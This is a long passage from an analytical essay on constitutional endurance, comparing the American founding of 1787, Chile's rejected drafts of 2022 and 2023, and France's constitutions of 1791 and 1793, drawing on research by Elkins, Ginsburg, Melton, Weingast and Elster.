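Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton expected long, specific constitutions to be brittle, but found in 2007 that they last slightly longer than short ones. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* (2009) lists detail as one of the three main supports of endurance, along with flexibility and inclusion. That may be correct, since a detailed text leaves less room for dispute about what counts as a breach. But the researchers revised their theory to fit this result, so the theory still needs new data to confirm it. The United States, whose constitution is short and very hard to amend, is a well-known exception to their model.

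### Does it help to let more people take part?

Inclusion probably helps a self-enforcing constitution last, because people left out of a bargain have less reason to defend it. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* argues that such a constitution has to advance the interests of politically powerful groups. Elkins and colleagues focus on legitimacy rather than power. They contrast Burma, whose military government handpicked a drafting body and isolated it outside the capital, with Brazil in 1987 and 1988, where citizens submitted their own proposals. Brazil's constitution was more than 41,000 words long, and it has outlasted most others in Latin America.

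Their statistical evidence that inclusion helps constitutions last is much weaker than their evidence for flexibility. Ratification by referendum or by an elected convention was associated with longer-lasting constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum may mean little. Even the result for democracies was only marginally significant, and they advise caution about such results. They also had no direct record of who took part in the drafting, so they relied on rough proxies, such as whether the country was becoming more democratic at the time.

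Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi examined participation more directly in *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015). They studied 138 constitutions that 118 countries adopted between 1974 and 2011, and scored public participation separately for drafting, debate and ratification. Participation in the drafting was followed by higher levels of democracy, and a referendum at the end did not make up for leaving the public out of the drafting. But they measured democracy, not how long the constitutions lasted. Governments that let the public in early may also have already intended to share power, which could explain part of the apparent effect of participation.

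Chile has since shown that an open process may not produce a constitution. After mass protests in 2019, 78% of voters in a referendum chose to replace the 1980 constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. They then elected a convention of 155 members, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and 17 seats for Indigenous peoples. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected its draft. In a second attempt, experts appointed by Congress wrote a draft, and an elected council revised it. About 56% of voters rejected that draft too, in December 2023.

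The left and independents dominated the convention, and conservatives held less than the third of the seats they needed to block an article. In the council, the right had enough seats to pass articles without the left. Both bodies were elected, and the convention looked more like the country than most legislatures do, but the drafters didn't need the consent of anyone outside the majority until the text went to voters.

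Other explanations are possible. Voting was voluntary in the election of the convention, and well under half of the electorate turned out, but it was compulsory in both final referendums. The convention may therefore have represented the people who voted for it fairly well and the rest of the country badly. Some Chileans probably used the 2022 vote to punish an unpopular government. Two referendums are too few to separate these causes.

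Both rejections left the 1980 constitution in force. Chileans had already amended it heavily since the return to democracy, and less than two weeks before the first vote, Congress lowered the majority required for further amendments to four-sevenths.

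## What did the American founding of 1787 settle, and what did it leave to war?

The American constitution is by most counts the oldest national constitution still in force. Its founders left open how far slavery could spread and whether a state could leave the Union, and Americans later fought a civil war over both questions. Anyone explaining why the constitution lasted also has to explain why it broke down in 1861.

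### Why the Articles of Confederation failed

Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress could ask the states for money and troops but could not make them comply. James Madison saw that this discouraged even willing states, because a state that doubted the others would pay had less reason to pay its own share. By the mid-1780s Congress could not manage its war debts. Britain kept forts on the frontier and shut American merchant ships out of the West Indies, and Congress could do little about either.

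After Rhode Island blocked the import duty, Congress proposed more amendments in 1783 and 1784, but none won the consent of all thirteen states. Virginia then invited the states to a separate meeting on trade, held at Annapolis in September 1786. Only twelve commissioners from five states came, too few to propose a reform of their own. New Jersey's commissioners had broader instructions than the rest, and the group used these to justify calling a larger convention at Philadelphia the following May. Every state except Rhode Island sent delegates.

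Mittal and colleagues think reformers might never have won support for a general convention if any of the earlier amendments had passed. The unanimity rule, which was supposed to protect the states from a stronger Congress, helped persuade reformers to abandon the Articles.

### Philadelphia and the nine-state rule

Congress had endorsed the convention "for the sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles, but on 29 May 1787 Virginia's governor, Edmund Randolph, presented a plan for a new government. The plan reflected Madison's view that no union could rest on the states' voluntary compliance. The new government would have a two-chamber legislature, an executive and courts, and would act directly on citizens. Madison also wanted Congress to be able to veto state laws, but the delegates refused.

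The delegates met behind closed doors for nearly four months and agreed to publish nothing. Madison later defended the secrecy, arguing that delegates who had taken a public position would have felt obliged to stick to it. Thomas Jefferson, then in Paris, called it an "abominable" precedent. Delegates did change their minds repeatedly, notably on how to choose a president, so Madison's defence has some force. But the public had no part in the debate until it had a finished text to accept or reject.

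The Articles of Confederation required Congress and all thirteen state legislatures to approve any change. The delegates instead wrote that the constitution would take effect once special conventions in nine states had approved it, but only among the states that ratified. This removed Rhode Island's veto. It also bypassed the state legislatures, which had the most power to lose, in favour of conventions elected for this one task. (Sieyès recommended something similar to the French in 1789.) Congress still forwarded the draft, though without endorsing it, and the legislatures called the conventions.

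Five states ratified quickly, three of them unanimously. Ratification was much harder in Massachusetts, where supporters won only by agreeing to recommend amendments for the first Congress to consider. According to the encyclopedia article *Constitution, Ratification of*, every later state except Maryland also proposed amendments when it ratified. The vote was close in three of the largest states. According to the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 110th Congress*, Massachusetts ratified by 187 votes to 168, Virginia by 89 to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. If ten delegates had switched sides in Massachusetts, six in Virginia or two in New York, that state would have rejected the Constitution.

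New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify on 21 June 1788, a few days before Virginia voted, so the constitution would have taken effect even if Virginia and New York had refused. But a union without them would have been much weaker, because Virginia had the largest population and New York lay between New England and the other states. The votes are good evidence that ratification could have failed, though it is harder to say what would have followed. Americans might have held a second convention or gone back to amending the Articles.

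According to Teaching American History's *Virginia's Ratification*, New York sent Congress a 25-item bill of rights and 31 other amendments. Many of the states' proposals would have weakened the new government, for instance by limiting its power to tax. Madison, who led the work on amendments in the first Congress, left most of these out and concentrated on individual rights. Congress sent twelve amendments to the states in 1789, and by the end of 1791 the states had ratified ten, the Bill of Rights. So opponents of the constitution got a list of rights but not the weaker government many of them wanted. They kept arguing about what particular clauses meant, but Mittal and colleagues find that they did not deny the constitution's legitimacy.

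North Carolina joined in November 1789. Rhode Island held out until May 1790, when it ratified by 34 votes to 32 after the US Senate had voted to cut off its trade. The nine-state rule let most states go ahead without the holdouts and then press them to join.

### The bargains over representation and slavery

The delegates spent most of their first seven weeks on representation. Large states wanted seats in proportion to population, small states wanted an equal number for each state, and slaveholding states wanted to count the people they enslaved as part of their population.

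| Bargain | What it did | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Senate seats | Gave every state two senators, whatever its population | Still in force |
| Three-fifths clause | Added three-fifths of a state's enslaved people to its free population when allotting House seats and direct taxes | The Fourteenth Amendment replaced it in 1868 |
| Fugitive slave clause | Required the return of enslaved people who escaped to another state | The Thirteenth Amendment left it without effect in 1865 |
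| Slave trade clause | Stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 | Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808 |

The three-fifths ratio came from the failed amendments of 1783, which would have used it to divide the costs of the union among the states. In 1787 it was applied to seats in the House, which gave the slave states more power. South Carolina had about 142,000 free and 107,000 enslaved inhabitants in 1790, so its population for apportionment was about 206,000. The clause also increased the slave states' weight in presidential elections, because a state's electoral votes depended partly on its House seats.

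The delegates struck a separate bargain over commerce. Southern delegates got a ban on export taxes, which protected their crops, and Northern delegates got a rule letting Congress regulate shipping by simple majority, rather than the two-thirds some Southerners had wanted.

Mittal and colleagues regard the conflict between large and small states as a false one, because a state's size does not give its people a distinct interest. Slavery was a real interest, and they think a lasting union of North and South had to accommodate it. Yet the founders gave their most durable protection to the states' equal representation in the Senate, which later became the slaveholders' main defence.

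### What Article V entrenched

Article V of the constitution sets out how to amend it. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can require Congress to call a convention to propose one. Either way, three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. With fifty states, 34 can demand a convention, 38 must ratify, and any 13 can block an amendment.

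The article also protected two matters from amendment. Nobody could amend the slave trade clause, or a related clause on direct taxes, before 1808, and no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The first protection expired on schedule. Congress banned the import of enslaved people as soon as it could, but slavery kept growing, from about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. The protection for the Senate has no end date, and its effects have grown as the population gap between states has widened. In 1790 Virginia had about thirteen times as many people as Delaware, and California now has more than sixty times as many as Wyoming.

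Researchers agree that the US Constitution is hard to amend, but disagree about how hard it is compared with others. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?*, in the California Law Review, reports a ranking that puts the United States near the top with Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Switzerland. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton say the evidence that the United States ranks first is shaky. On their measure of amendment culture, the United States scores zero because its previous constitution, the Articles of Confederation, was never amended.

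Balkinization's *Why Amendment Difficulty Matters* (2023) argues that the main barrier is the two-thirds vote in Congress, since the states have approved most of the amendments Congress sent them (27 of 33). But Congress has little reason to send an amendment that the states seem likely to reject, so the high success rate does not show that ratification is easy.

### The balance between free and slave states

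Weingast (2002) argues in *Institutions and Political Commitment* that the clauses on slavery did not give slaveholders enough protection, because a hostile majority in Congress could still have damaged slavery through ordinary laws. In his account, an informal practice of keeping the number of free and slave states equal reassured slaveholders. By 1796 there were eight of each. Since every state had two senators, the North and the South each held half the Senate and could block national legislation. The North had a majority in the House, but its politicians had little to gain from antislavery bills that would fail in the Senate.

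In 1819 Missouri applied to join as a slave state, which would have tipped the balance between free and slave states. The House agreed to admit it only if it gradually freed its slaves, and Southern senators blocked that condition. Under the compromise of 1820, Maine separated from Massachusetts and entered as a free state alongside Missouri, and Congress divided the remaining western territory into free and slave areas. Over the next three decades, Congress kept the number of free and slave states equal, admitting Arkansas and Michigan in the 1830s and Florida, Texas, Iowa and Wisconsin in the 1840s.

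Under the theory of self-enforcement, the Senate veto lowered the stakes of losing an election. Mittal and Weingast conclude that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 "but for the issue of slavery". The agreement depended only on parties strong enough to break it, and the enslaved people whose lives it governed had no say.

California joined as a free state in 1850 without a slave state to match it, and attempts to make Kansas a slave state failed. Weingast gives two reasons why leaders could not restore the balance. The cotton boom had raised the price of slaves so much that slavery was no longer profitable in the remaining western territory. Immigration had also increased the North's population, so the voters who decided national elections were less sympathetic to the South. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 without an electoral vote from any slave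 state. He opposed the expansion of slavery but promised to leave it alone where it existed. He could not bind the next president to that promise, and without new slave states the South could not regain its veto. Eleven of the fifteen slave states seceded.

This account does not easily explain the timing of secession. The slave states lost their equality in the Senate in 1850, but none seceded for another ten years. Weingast can answer that Democratic leaders were still trying to restore the balance through Kansas. But Southerners also had great influence in the Democratic Party and on the Supreme Court during that decade, so the balance of states was probably one of several protections for slavery.

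Slaveholders also still had the protection of Article V, which requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. The fifteen slave states could have blocked an amendment to abolish slavery until the union had sixty states, and it has fifty today. Just before Lincoln took office, Congress approved an amendment that would have barred any future amendment giving Congress power over slavery in the states. By then seven states had seceded, and none came back. This fits Weingast's view that slaveholders wanted the power to stop hostile laws, and that a written guarantee was a poor substitute. Congress could still have closed the western territories to slavery, or stopped enforcing the return of people who escaped, without abolishing slavery itself.

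The founders also set no rule on whether a state could secede. When Virginia's convention ratified the constitution, it declared that the people could take back the powers they granted if the government abused them. Virginia's secession ordinance of 1861 quoted that declaration. The Union army settled the question by winning the Civil War, before the Supreme Court ruled in 1869 that the union was indissoluble.

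### A second founding

The war killed more than 600,000 soldiers. Three amendments followed, and the historian Eric Foner calls them a second founding. The Thirteenth Amendment (1865) abolished slavery. The Fourteenth (1868) made everyone born in the country a citizen, with narrow exceptions, and required the states to give people due process and the equal protection of the laws. The Fifteenth (1870) barred the states and the federal government from denying anyone the vote because of race.

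By the procedural test, the three Reconstruction amendments amended the Constitution rather than replacing it. But they depended on the Union's military victory, because slaveholding states could have blocked all three in peacetime. Eight of the 27 states that first ratified the Thirteenth Amendment had belonged to the Confederacy, and their new governments held power because the Union had won. Congress then required most of the former Confederate states to ratify the Fourteenth before they could regain their seats.

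The new text also went largely unenforced for decades. In 1873 the Supreme Court reduced the Fourteenth Amendment's protection for citizens' "privileges or immunities" to a short list of minor rights. The political settlement of 1877 removed federal troops from Southern politics, and Southern states then kept most Black citizens from voting until the 1960s. The end of slavery had increased the South's representation, because former slaves now counted in full.

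Whether the first founding failed depends on the standard used to judge it. Mittal and colleagues see the war as a clash between two incompatible ideas of the union rather than a constitutional failure in itself. They point out that Americans had resolved earlier sectional crises within the constitution, and that within 25 years of the war's outbreak the Southern states were back in the union on roughly their old terms, apart from slavery. That is a fair defence of the constitution as a framework for government, but in 1861 the constitution was no longer self-enforcing. An army restored it, and the victors then changed the part of the bargain that had led to the war.

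### What the founding fixed

The founding had its clearest lasting effect on institutions. The House, Senate, presidency and Supreme Court still do recognisable versions of their original jobs, and Americans held national elections on schedule even during the Civil War. Even the Confederates copied most of the 1787 text when they wrote their own constitution in 1861, though they added explicit protection for slavery and limited the president to one six-year term. But the system has changed in important ways. Political parties turned the electors who choose the president into a formality, and voters have elected senators directly since 1913.

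Americans have amended the Constitution only 27 times, but its meaning has changed far more, starting almost at once. Three days before the convention ended, Madison moved to give Congress the power to charter corporations, and the delegates rejected the motion, eight states to three. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, persuaded President George Washington that Congress could charter a national bank anyway, under its power to pass laws "necessary and proper" to its other tasks. According to another essay from Balkinization (2015), no amendment in decades has come close to capturing the constitutional changes that actually took place.

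The founding's settlement of power and wealth lasted only in part. It protected slavery for over seventy years, and the amendment procedure offered no realistic way to end slavery peacefully. War abolished that form of wealth, and most owners received no compensation. Small states kept their extra power because the winning side had no need to change it. The text does not seem to have fixed what people thought was right. The founders' generation denied most women the vote, and many of its members owned slaves, but later Americans came to condemn both practices while still admiring the constitution.

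### Did colonial self-government matter more?

A rival view gives most of the credit to what Americans had learned before 1787. In *On Revolution* (1963), the political philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that the colonists had long practice making agreements and governing themselves through towns and assemblies, so the revolution could remove the king and still leave a working authority in place. In *Democracy in America*, Tocqueville likewise considered a people's habits more important than its laws, noting that Mexico had copied much of the American federal system without getting similar results.

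In *How We the People Lost Control of Our Lives*, the historian Jill Lepore counts at least twenty constitutions that the thirteen states adopted between 1776 and 1787. In 1778 the towns of Massachusetts rejected a draft constitution, mainly because the legislature had written it. The state then held a special convention, which wrote the constitution of 1780 that is still in force. By the time the delegates met in Philadelphia, Americans knew what a constitutional convention was and largely agreed on what made one legitimate.

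These habits of self-government help explain how the founders could replace a government without force. But Americans had the same habits under the Articles, and Congress still could not raise money. Nor did the habits prevent secession, which most of the seceding states carried out through specially elected conventions, the same device that had brought them into the union. Mexico is only one comparison, and it also faced foreign invasion and repeated coups. Self-government was probably necessary for the constitution to work, but the text of 1787 shaped much of the resulting national government, including the states' equal representation in the Senate.

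### The exception to the model

The constitution has lasted longer than the statistics would predict. It scores low on all three features that Elkins and colleagues identified as helping constitutions last: flexibility, detail and inclusion. They compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117. Her long life is not a reason to smoke, and they think drafters who want a constitution to last should be equally wary of copying the American model.

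One exception does not refute a probabilistic model, since even on its estimates a few hard-to-amend constitutions should last a long time. The American constitution may also be more flexible than it looks, because courts and Congress can change how it works without changing the text. Norway's constitution of 1814 has lasted almost as long and is a more typical case. Ginsburg and Melton credit its survival to how easy it is to amend, as The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports. They found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years.

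### The decline of amendment

Lepore thinks the constitution's inflexibility has become dangerous. In *Constitution was made to be amended. So what's stopping us?* (2026), an excerpt from her history of the constitution, she describes amendment as the founders' way to allow change without violence. Members of Congress have introduced some 12,000 amendments, of which 27 have succeeded. The states have passed nearly 7,000 of the more than 10,000 amendments proposed to their own constitutions since 1789. She dates the last meaningful federal amendment to 1971, when the voting age fell to 18.

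In Lepore's account, the parties then became too polarised to assemble the majorities needed for an amendment, and both sides sought change through the Supreme Court. Opponents of abortion, for example, failed to win an amendment and worked to change the judges instead. Many of the new judges favoured originalism, the view that courts should read the constitution according to its meaning when Americans adopted it. She argues that this has left the country with a text it can neither amend nor freely reinterpret.

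The long gap since 1971 has precedents. Lepore (2025), in *How Originalism Killed the Constitution*, notes that Americans ratified no amendments between 1804 and 1865, or between 1870 and 1913. Both gaps ended around major wars, which supports her worry more than the current gap's length does. Her case against originalism is weaker. She says that Franklin Roosevelt largely gave up on amendments in the 1930s and put pressure on the Supreme Court instead, decades before originalism had a name, so originalism looks more like a result of the turn to the courts than its cause. The lawyer Bryan Garner (2025), in *A New Smear of Originalism*, also disputes that it is a recent invention.

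Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, objects that Lepore treats the written text as if it were the whole constitution. He argues that rulings, laws and popular beliefs have kept the constitution up to date, and that a high failure rate for amendments does not prove the procedure is too strict, because many of the failed amendments would have done harm. He also notes that the states ratified an amendment on congressional pay in 1992. But Congress proposed that amendment in 1789, so its ratification is little evidence that Congress can still agree on a new one. Tribe is right that Americans have other ways to adapt, but they cannot easily use them to change features that the text states plainly, such as the Electoral College or equal Senate seats.

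Some Americans want to bypass Congress by using the convention route in Article V, which nobody has ever completed. The best-known campaign, Convention of States, seeks term limits for federal officials and limits on federal spending and power. Kansas became the twentieth state to join in early 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Convention of States hits 20. Here’s what happens at 34*. The Congressional Research Service's *The Article V Convention to Propose Constitutional Amendments* (2017) recorded that the campaign then claimed twelve states, and that a separate campaign for a balanced budget claimed 28. The budget campaign has not grown since.

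Other supporters say the states reached the threshold long ago. In *It is time for a state to take Congress to court*, Steve Hanke and David Walker (2026) count 39 states with active applications in 1979, thirty concerning fiscal responsibility and nine asking for a convention on any subject. Hanke and Walker want a state attorney general to sue Congress for failing to call a convention. The Congressional Research Service counts only applications on the same subject and close together in time, according to Townhall's *Let’s Take Kamala Up on Her Proposal of ‘No Bad Ideas’* (2026), and by that test no campaign has enough. Article V does not specify whether applications must share a subject or be close together in time, or who should count them.

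Opponents on the right and left, including the John Birch Society and Common Cause, fear that a modern convention would rewrite the whole constitution. Hanke and Walker reply that most states have asked for a fiscal convention and would keep it to that subject. But the delegates of 1787 also had a limited task, and they ignored it. Today 38 states would have to ratify any proposal, which is a much stronger safeguard, although the delegates of 1787 changed the ratification rule too. They succeeded because Congress and most state legislatures agreed that the Articles were failing and helped to replace them. A modern convention would need similar cooperation to do the same.

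## Why did the French constitutions of 1791 and 1793 fail, and what outlived them?

Louis XVI accepted France's first written constitution in September 1791, and it collapsed the following August. Voters approved a second in the summer of 1793, but it never took effect. Much from those years has lasted, though, including most of the map of local government and a declaration of rights that French judges still apply.

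### How a meeting about taxes became a constituent assembly

The French deputies, unlike the Americans of 1787, had to take power from the old order before they could write a constitution. The monarchy had overspent on its armed forces, and Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General mainly to raise money. Jon Elster, a social theorist who has compared the French assembly with the Philadelphia convention, argues in *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995) that the making of the first French constitution was therefore a cause of the Revolution rather than an effect.

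Several of the king's decisions worked against him, as Elster explains in *La constituante de 1789-1791*, a summary of his lectures at the Collège de France. The election rules gave parish priests a large share of the clergy's seats, which helped the commoners win over part of that order. The rules also let commoners choose nobles and clergymen to represent them, and Sieyès and the Comte de Mirabeau were elected this way. Louis also held the Estates-General at Versailles, within reach of the Paris crowds.

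On 17 June 1789, after weeks of deadlock over how to vote, the deputies of the Third Estate declared themselves the National Assembly. Three days later they swore not to disperse until France had a constitution. Louis XVI gave way and told the clergy and nobility to join them, but he also moved troops towards Paris. He withdrew the troops after Parisians stormed the Bastille on 14 July. The deputies had arrived with written instructions from their voters, but the Assembly soon decided that these were not binding.

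The crowds that saved the Assembly also narrowed its choices. A group of moderates wanted a constitution on British lines, with an upper house and a king who could block any law. Elster thinks they lost mainly because of pressure from the Paris crowds, which they had themselves encouraged as a weapon against the king. In September 1789 the Assembly rejected an upper house by 849 votes to 89. Some deputies on the right helped defeat the moderates, hoping that a bad constitution would fail sooner.

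### The constitution of 1791

The Assembly took two years to finish its text, and governed the country in the meantime. It gave the king a "suspensive" veto, which could delay a law but not block it permanently. If he refused a law in 1791, it could take effect only if the next two legislatures, due in 1793 and 1795, each passed it again in the same words. The king could not dissolve the legislature to break such a deadlock, and the legislature could force out his ministers only by prosecuting them. According to Elster's *L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), Nicolas Bergasse, one of the moderates, had warned that a veto of this kind would not make the legislature think again, because its vanity would stop it from backing down.

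The 1791 constitution divided men into active citizens, who could vote, and passive citizens, who had only civil rights. An active citizen had to be at least 25, pay direct taxes worth three days' wages, and not be a servant. About 4.3 million men qualified, or roughly three in five. They chose electors from among the better-off, and the electors chose the deputies. This system was hard to reconcile with the Assembly's declaration that men are born equal in rights. Elster finds that the need to uphold the principle of equality changed how the deputies justified such exclusions and slightly changed the exclusions themselves.

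| | Constitution of 1791 | Constitution of 1793 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could vote | Men of 25 or over who paid enough tax | Nearly all men of 21 or over |
| Legislature | One chamber, elected every two years | One chamber, elected every year |
| Executive | A hereditary king and the ministers he chose | A council of 24, chosen by the legislature |
| Who could block a law | The king, until two more legislatures had passed it | Local voters' assemblies, by forcing a referendum |
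| How to amend it | Three legislatures in a row had to ask for a change, and a fourth, enlarged, decided | Local voters' assemblies could demand a vote on calling a convention |

The 1791 amendment rule was even slower than it looks in the table. The first two legislatures could not propose any change, so the three requests could not begin until 1795, and no amendment could pass before 1801.

In May 1791 the deputies also barred themselves from sitting in the next legislature. Maximilien Robespierre, who proposed the rule, argued that nobody should be able to suspect them of designing offices for themselves. The vote was unanimous, though Elster suspects that some deputies wanted to keep their rivals out and others feared losing an election. Most historians think the rule was a disaster, because it handed a new and fragile constitution to 745 men who had not written it. But the rule addressed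 a real conflict of interest, since the Assembly was a working legislature deciding how much power legislatures should have.

### From the church settlement to the fall of the monarchy

By then the Assembly had made an enemy of much of the Catholic Church. It had taken over church property in 1789 to pay the state's debts, and in 1790 it turned priests into salaried officials whom local voters elected. When it demanded an oath of loyalty, nearly all the bishops and about half the parish priests refused. Louis, a devout Catholic, had signed these laws against his conscience.

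On the night of 20 June 1791, Louis XVI fled Paris with his family and headed for loyal troops near the eastern frontier. He left a document repudiating most of what he had agreed to since 1789. Local people stopped him at Varennes, and the Assembly brought him back. Its leaders had nearly finished a constitution that needed a king, so they claimed he had been abducted. In July the National Guard fired on a Paris crowd that had gathered to sign a petition against keeping him on the throne. The Assembly suspended Louis until he accepted the finished constitution, which he did in September.

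The new legislature met in October and soon clashed with Louis. He vetoed its measures against nobles who had fled abroad and priests who had refused the oath. In April 1792 the legislature voted almost unanimously to declare war on Austria. The Girondins, a loose group of deputies who pressed for the war, expected it to expose traitors at home, while Louis hoped that a French defeat would restore his authority. The campaign began badly. In June he vetoed a plan to station 20,000 provincial guardsmen near Paris, and in July the commander of the invading army threatened to destroy the city if anyone harmed the royal family.

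On 10 August armed Parisians and guardsmen from the provinces stormed the king's palace. The legislature suspended him and called elections, open to nearly all adult men, for a Convention to write a new constitution. The constitution of 1791 gave the legislature no power to do this.

### Approved in August, suspended in October

The Convention abolished the monarchy in September 1792 and executed Louis in January 1793. The next month the mathematician Condorcet presented a long draft constitution on behalf of a committee close to the Girondins. Under it, voters would have elected ministers directly, and any citizen could have started a process to challenge a law. The Jacobins, Robespierre's radical club, saw the plan as a way to weaken Paris and set up ministers who could rival the legislature. The Convention debated the draft through the spring without adopting it.

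On 2 June armed Parisians surrounded the Convention and forced it to order the arrest of 29 Girondin deputies. Five Jacobins then drafted a much shorter constitution in about a week, and the Convention passed it on 24 June. *Constitution of 1793*, from the Center for History and New Media, highlights its commitment to political democracy. The new constitution removed all property tests for voting and office and obliged the government to guarantee a right to subsistence while still protecting private property.

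The Convention put the 1793 constitution to a referendum in July. In early August it announced about 1.8 million votes in favour and fewer than 12,000 against. Between a quarter and a third of eligible men probably took part. Most voted aloud in front of their neighbours in local assemblies, and the regions in open revolt mostly did not vote. The margin is therefore weak evidence of how many people would have supported the constitution in a secret ballot.

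Even so, many people had good reasons to vote yes, whether they hated the Jacobins or admired them. Several large cities had rebelled against the purge of the Girondins, and a constitution offered a way to end the conflict without either side winning. It also meant new elections, which would end the Convention.

The prospect of new elections also explains why the Convention never applied the text. On 11 August, the day after a festival celebrating the constitution, a deputy proposed preparing for elections. Robespierre told the Jacobin Club that evening that nothing could save the republic if a new assembly replaced the Convention. The deputies stored the text in a cedar chest in their meeting hall. On 10 October they decreed that the government would be "revolutionary until the peace", which left power with the Convention and its committees.

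The Convention did not bring back the constitution of 1793 when France made peace with Prussia and Spain in 1795, although the war with Austria and Britain went on. By then Robespierre was dead and his opponents controlled the Convention. When hungry Parisians invaded the hall that spring to demand bread and the constitution of 1793, the deputies crushed the rising and wrote a different constitution. It began with a *Déclaration des droits et des devoirs de l'homme et du citoyen*, which added duties to rights, as some deputies had wanted in 1789. The deputies of 1791 had barred themselves from the next legislature, but those of 1795 required voters to choose two-thirds of its members from the Convention. The new constitution lasted four years, until Napoleon Bonaparte's coup.

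### Why did the constitutions fail?

The theory of self-enforcement implies that the constitution of 1791 needed a king who expected to do worse by breaking it. Louis thought he would gain more by escaping, and later by waiting for foreign armies. This is the best single explanation for the constitution's fall, and the document he left behind when he fled in June 1791 is strong evidence for it. But a more willing king would still have faced a hostile church and Parisians who could march on his palace. The Paris radicals also came to expect more from force than from obeying the constitution.

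The 1791 constitution had no way to settle a quarrel between king and legislature, and this did more harm than its ban on amendments before 1801. In wartime, nobody could wait until 1795 to override a veto. The constitution fell after less than a year, and few amendment procedures would have worked fast enough to save it. It did provide that a king gave up the throne if he failed to formally oppose an army fighting the nation in his name. But when Paris petitioned for the king's removal a week before the rising, the legislature could not agree on an answer.

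War turned that quarrel into a question of treason. The deputies and the king both chose the war of 1792, partly because each hoped to use it against the other, so the war was partly a result of the 1791 constitution's failure as well as a cause. With foreign armies on French soil and civil war in the west, the Convention had good reason to postpone elections under the constitution of 1793, but war does not explain why it abandoned that constitution for good.

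The historian François Furet instead attributed the failure to the revolutionaries' ideas. He argued that they transferred the king's absolute sovereignty to the people, whom they imagined as having a single will. Politics then became a contest over who spoke for the people, and opponents were treated as the people's enemies. Arendt's *On Revolution* makes a related argument, that the Americans derived power from the people but law from a constitution, whereas the French derived both from the people's will, which was too changeable to support lasting institutions.

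The Convention's report on the festival of August 1793, the *Procès-verbal des monumens, de la Marche et des Discours de la Fête*, offers some evidence for this. It praises the speed of the drafting, arguing that nature's maxims need no long discussion. It also claims that the French had adopted the text everywhere "par les mêmes acclamations" ("with the same acclamations"), although part of the country was in revolt. The men who stormed the palace in 1792 and surrounded the Convention in 1793 also claimed to act for the people.

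Yet the deputies of 1789 to 1791 did not think the people's will was simple or obvious. Antoine Barnave, one of their leaders, told them that a wish was not a true wish until common deliberation had informed it. The constitution of 1793 gave voters regular ways to object to laws, but the Convention prevented voters from using them. Ideas about the popular will made it easier for the Convention's deputies to justify staying in power, but they also had plain reasons to stay, including fear for their lives.

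### Arguing and bargaining

Elster puts more weight on the setting. He distinguishes arguing, in which people try to persuade each other with reasons that have to pass as true and fair, from bargaining, in which they exchange threats and promises that have to be credible. Every constituent assembly does both, but Philadelphia and Paris did so under very different conditions.

The Philadelphia convention had 55 members and the Paris assembly about 1,200, according to *Introducing Constituent Assemblies*. Gouverneur Morris, a Philadelphia delegate then living in Paris, complained about the disorder of the French debates. The Americans met in secret, so delegates could speak openly about their states' interests and trade concessions, while the French met in front of a public gallery. Elster thinks that publicity leads speakers to hide their interests, since admitting to them looks bad, and that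 it rewards passionate speeches about principle.

The threats also came from different places. In Philadelphia, delegates warned that their own states would leave the union. Southern threats over slavery succeeded, but threats from states that wanted Senate seats allocated by population failed. In Paris, the threats came from outside the hall, first from royal troops and later from crowds, and only the crowds succeeded.

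This comparison suggests why the French text had so little support from the people who could wreck it. The American states that might have walked out had delegates at the Philadelphia convention, which won their consent through concessions. Louis had no seat in the Assembly and had to accept a nearly finished constitution to get his powers back. There were good arguments for a suspensive veto, but they gave him no reason to abide by it. Still, bargaining does not guarantee a just or lasting constitution, as the American bargain over slavery shows.

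Comparing only two assemblies cannot separate the effects of secrecy, size and crowds from those of everything else that differed between the countries. Elster also slightly overstates the difference in motives. He says that the Americans had no opportunity to reserve places for themselves, because their convention would dissolve once it had finished. But in a passage quoted in his lecture slides, *Les décisions collectives (suite)* (2011), Benjamin Franklin noted that several young delegates would probably sit in the new Senate, and that a generous salary would make it look as if they had created the places for themselves. Many delegates did go on to hold federal office, and their experience probably helped the new government.

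### What outlived the constitutions

France has had some fifteen constitutions since 1789, but it has kept several of the Revolution's other changes. The National Assembly declared in the preamble to *The Constitution of 1791* that nobility, hereditary distinctions and the feudal regime no longer existed. Napoleon and the restored kings created titles again, but nobody brought back feudal dues, the payments in money, crops or labour that peasants owed to their lords.

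The Assembly had announced the end of the feudal regime on the night of 4 August 1789. Peasants across France were attacking manor houses, and Elster thinks the deputies acted partly out of fear. The law that followed was narrower than the announcement. Peasants could stop paying the dues attached to land only by buying them out, typically for twenty to twenty-five times the annual amount. Most refused to pay either the dues or the buyout price. The legislature cancelled most of the dues in August 1792, and the Convention cancelled the rest without compensation in July 1793.

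The settlement lasted because millions of people gained from it and would have resisted a reversal. The state's sales of church and noble land lasted for the same reason. When the monarchy returned in 1814, its charter guaranteed the buyers' ownership. A law of 1825 compensated nobles for the land they had lost but did not give it back.

In early 1790 the Assembly replaced the old provinces with 83 departments of roughly similar size, each with a chief town that most inhabitants could reach within a day. Both revolutionary constitutions kept them, and so did every later regime. They lasted because governments found them a convenient way to run the country from Paris, which fits Tocqueville's view that the Revolution completed the monarchy's work of centralisation. France now has about a hundred departments, many with their original names and nearly the same borders.

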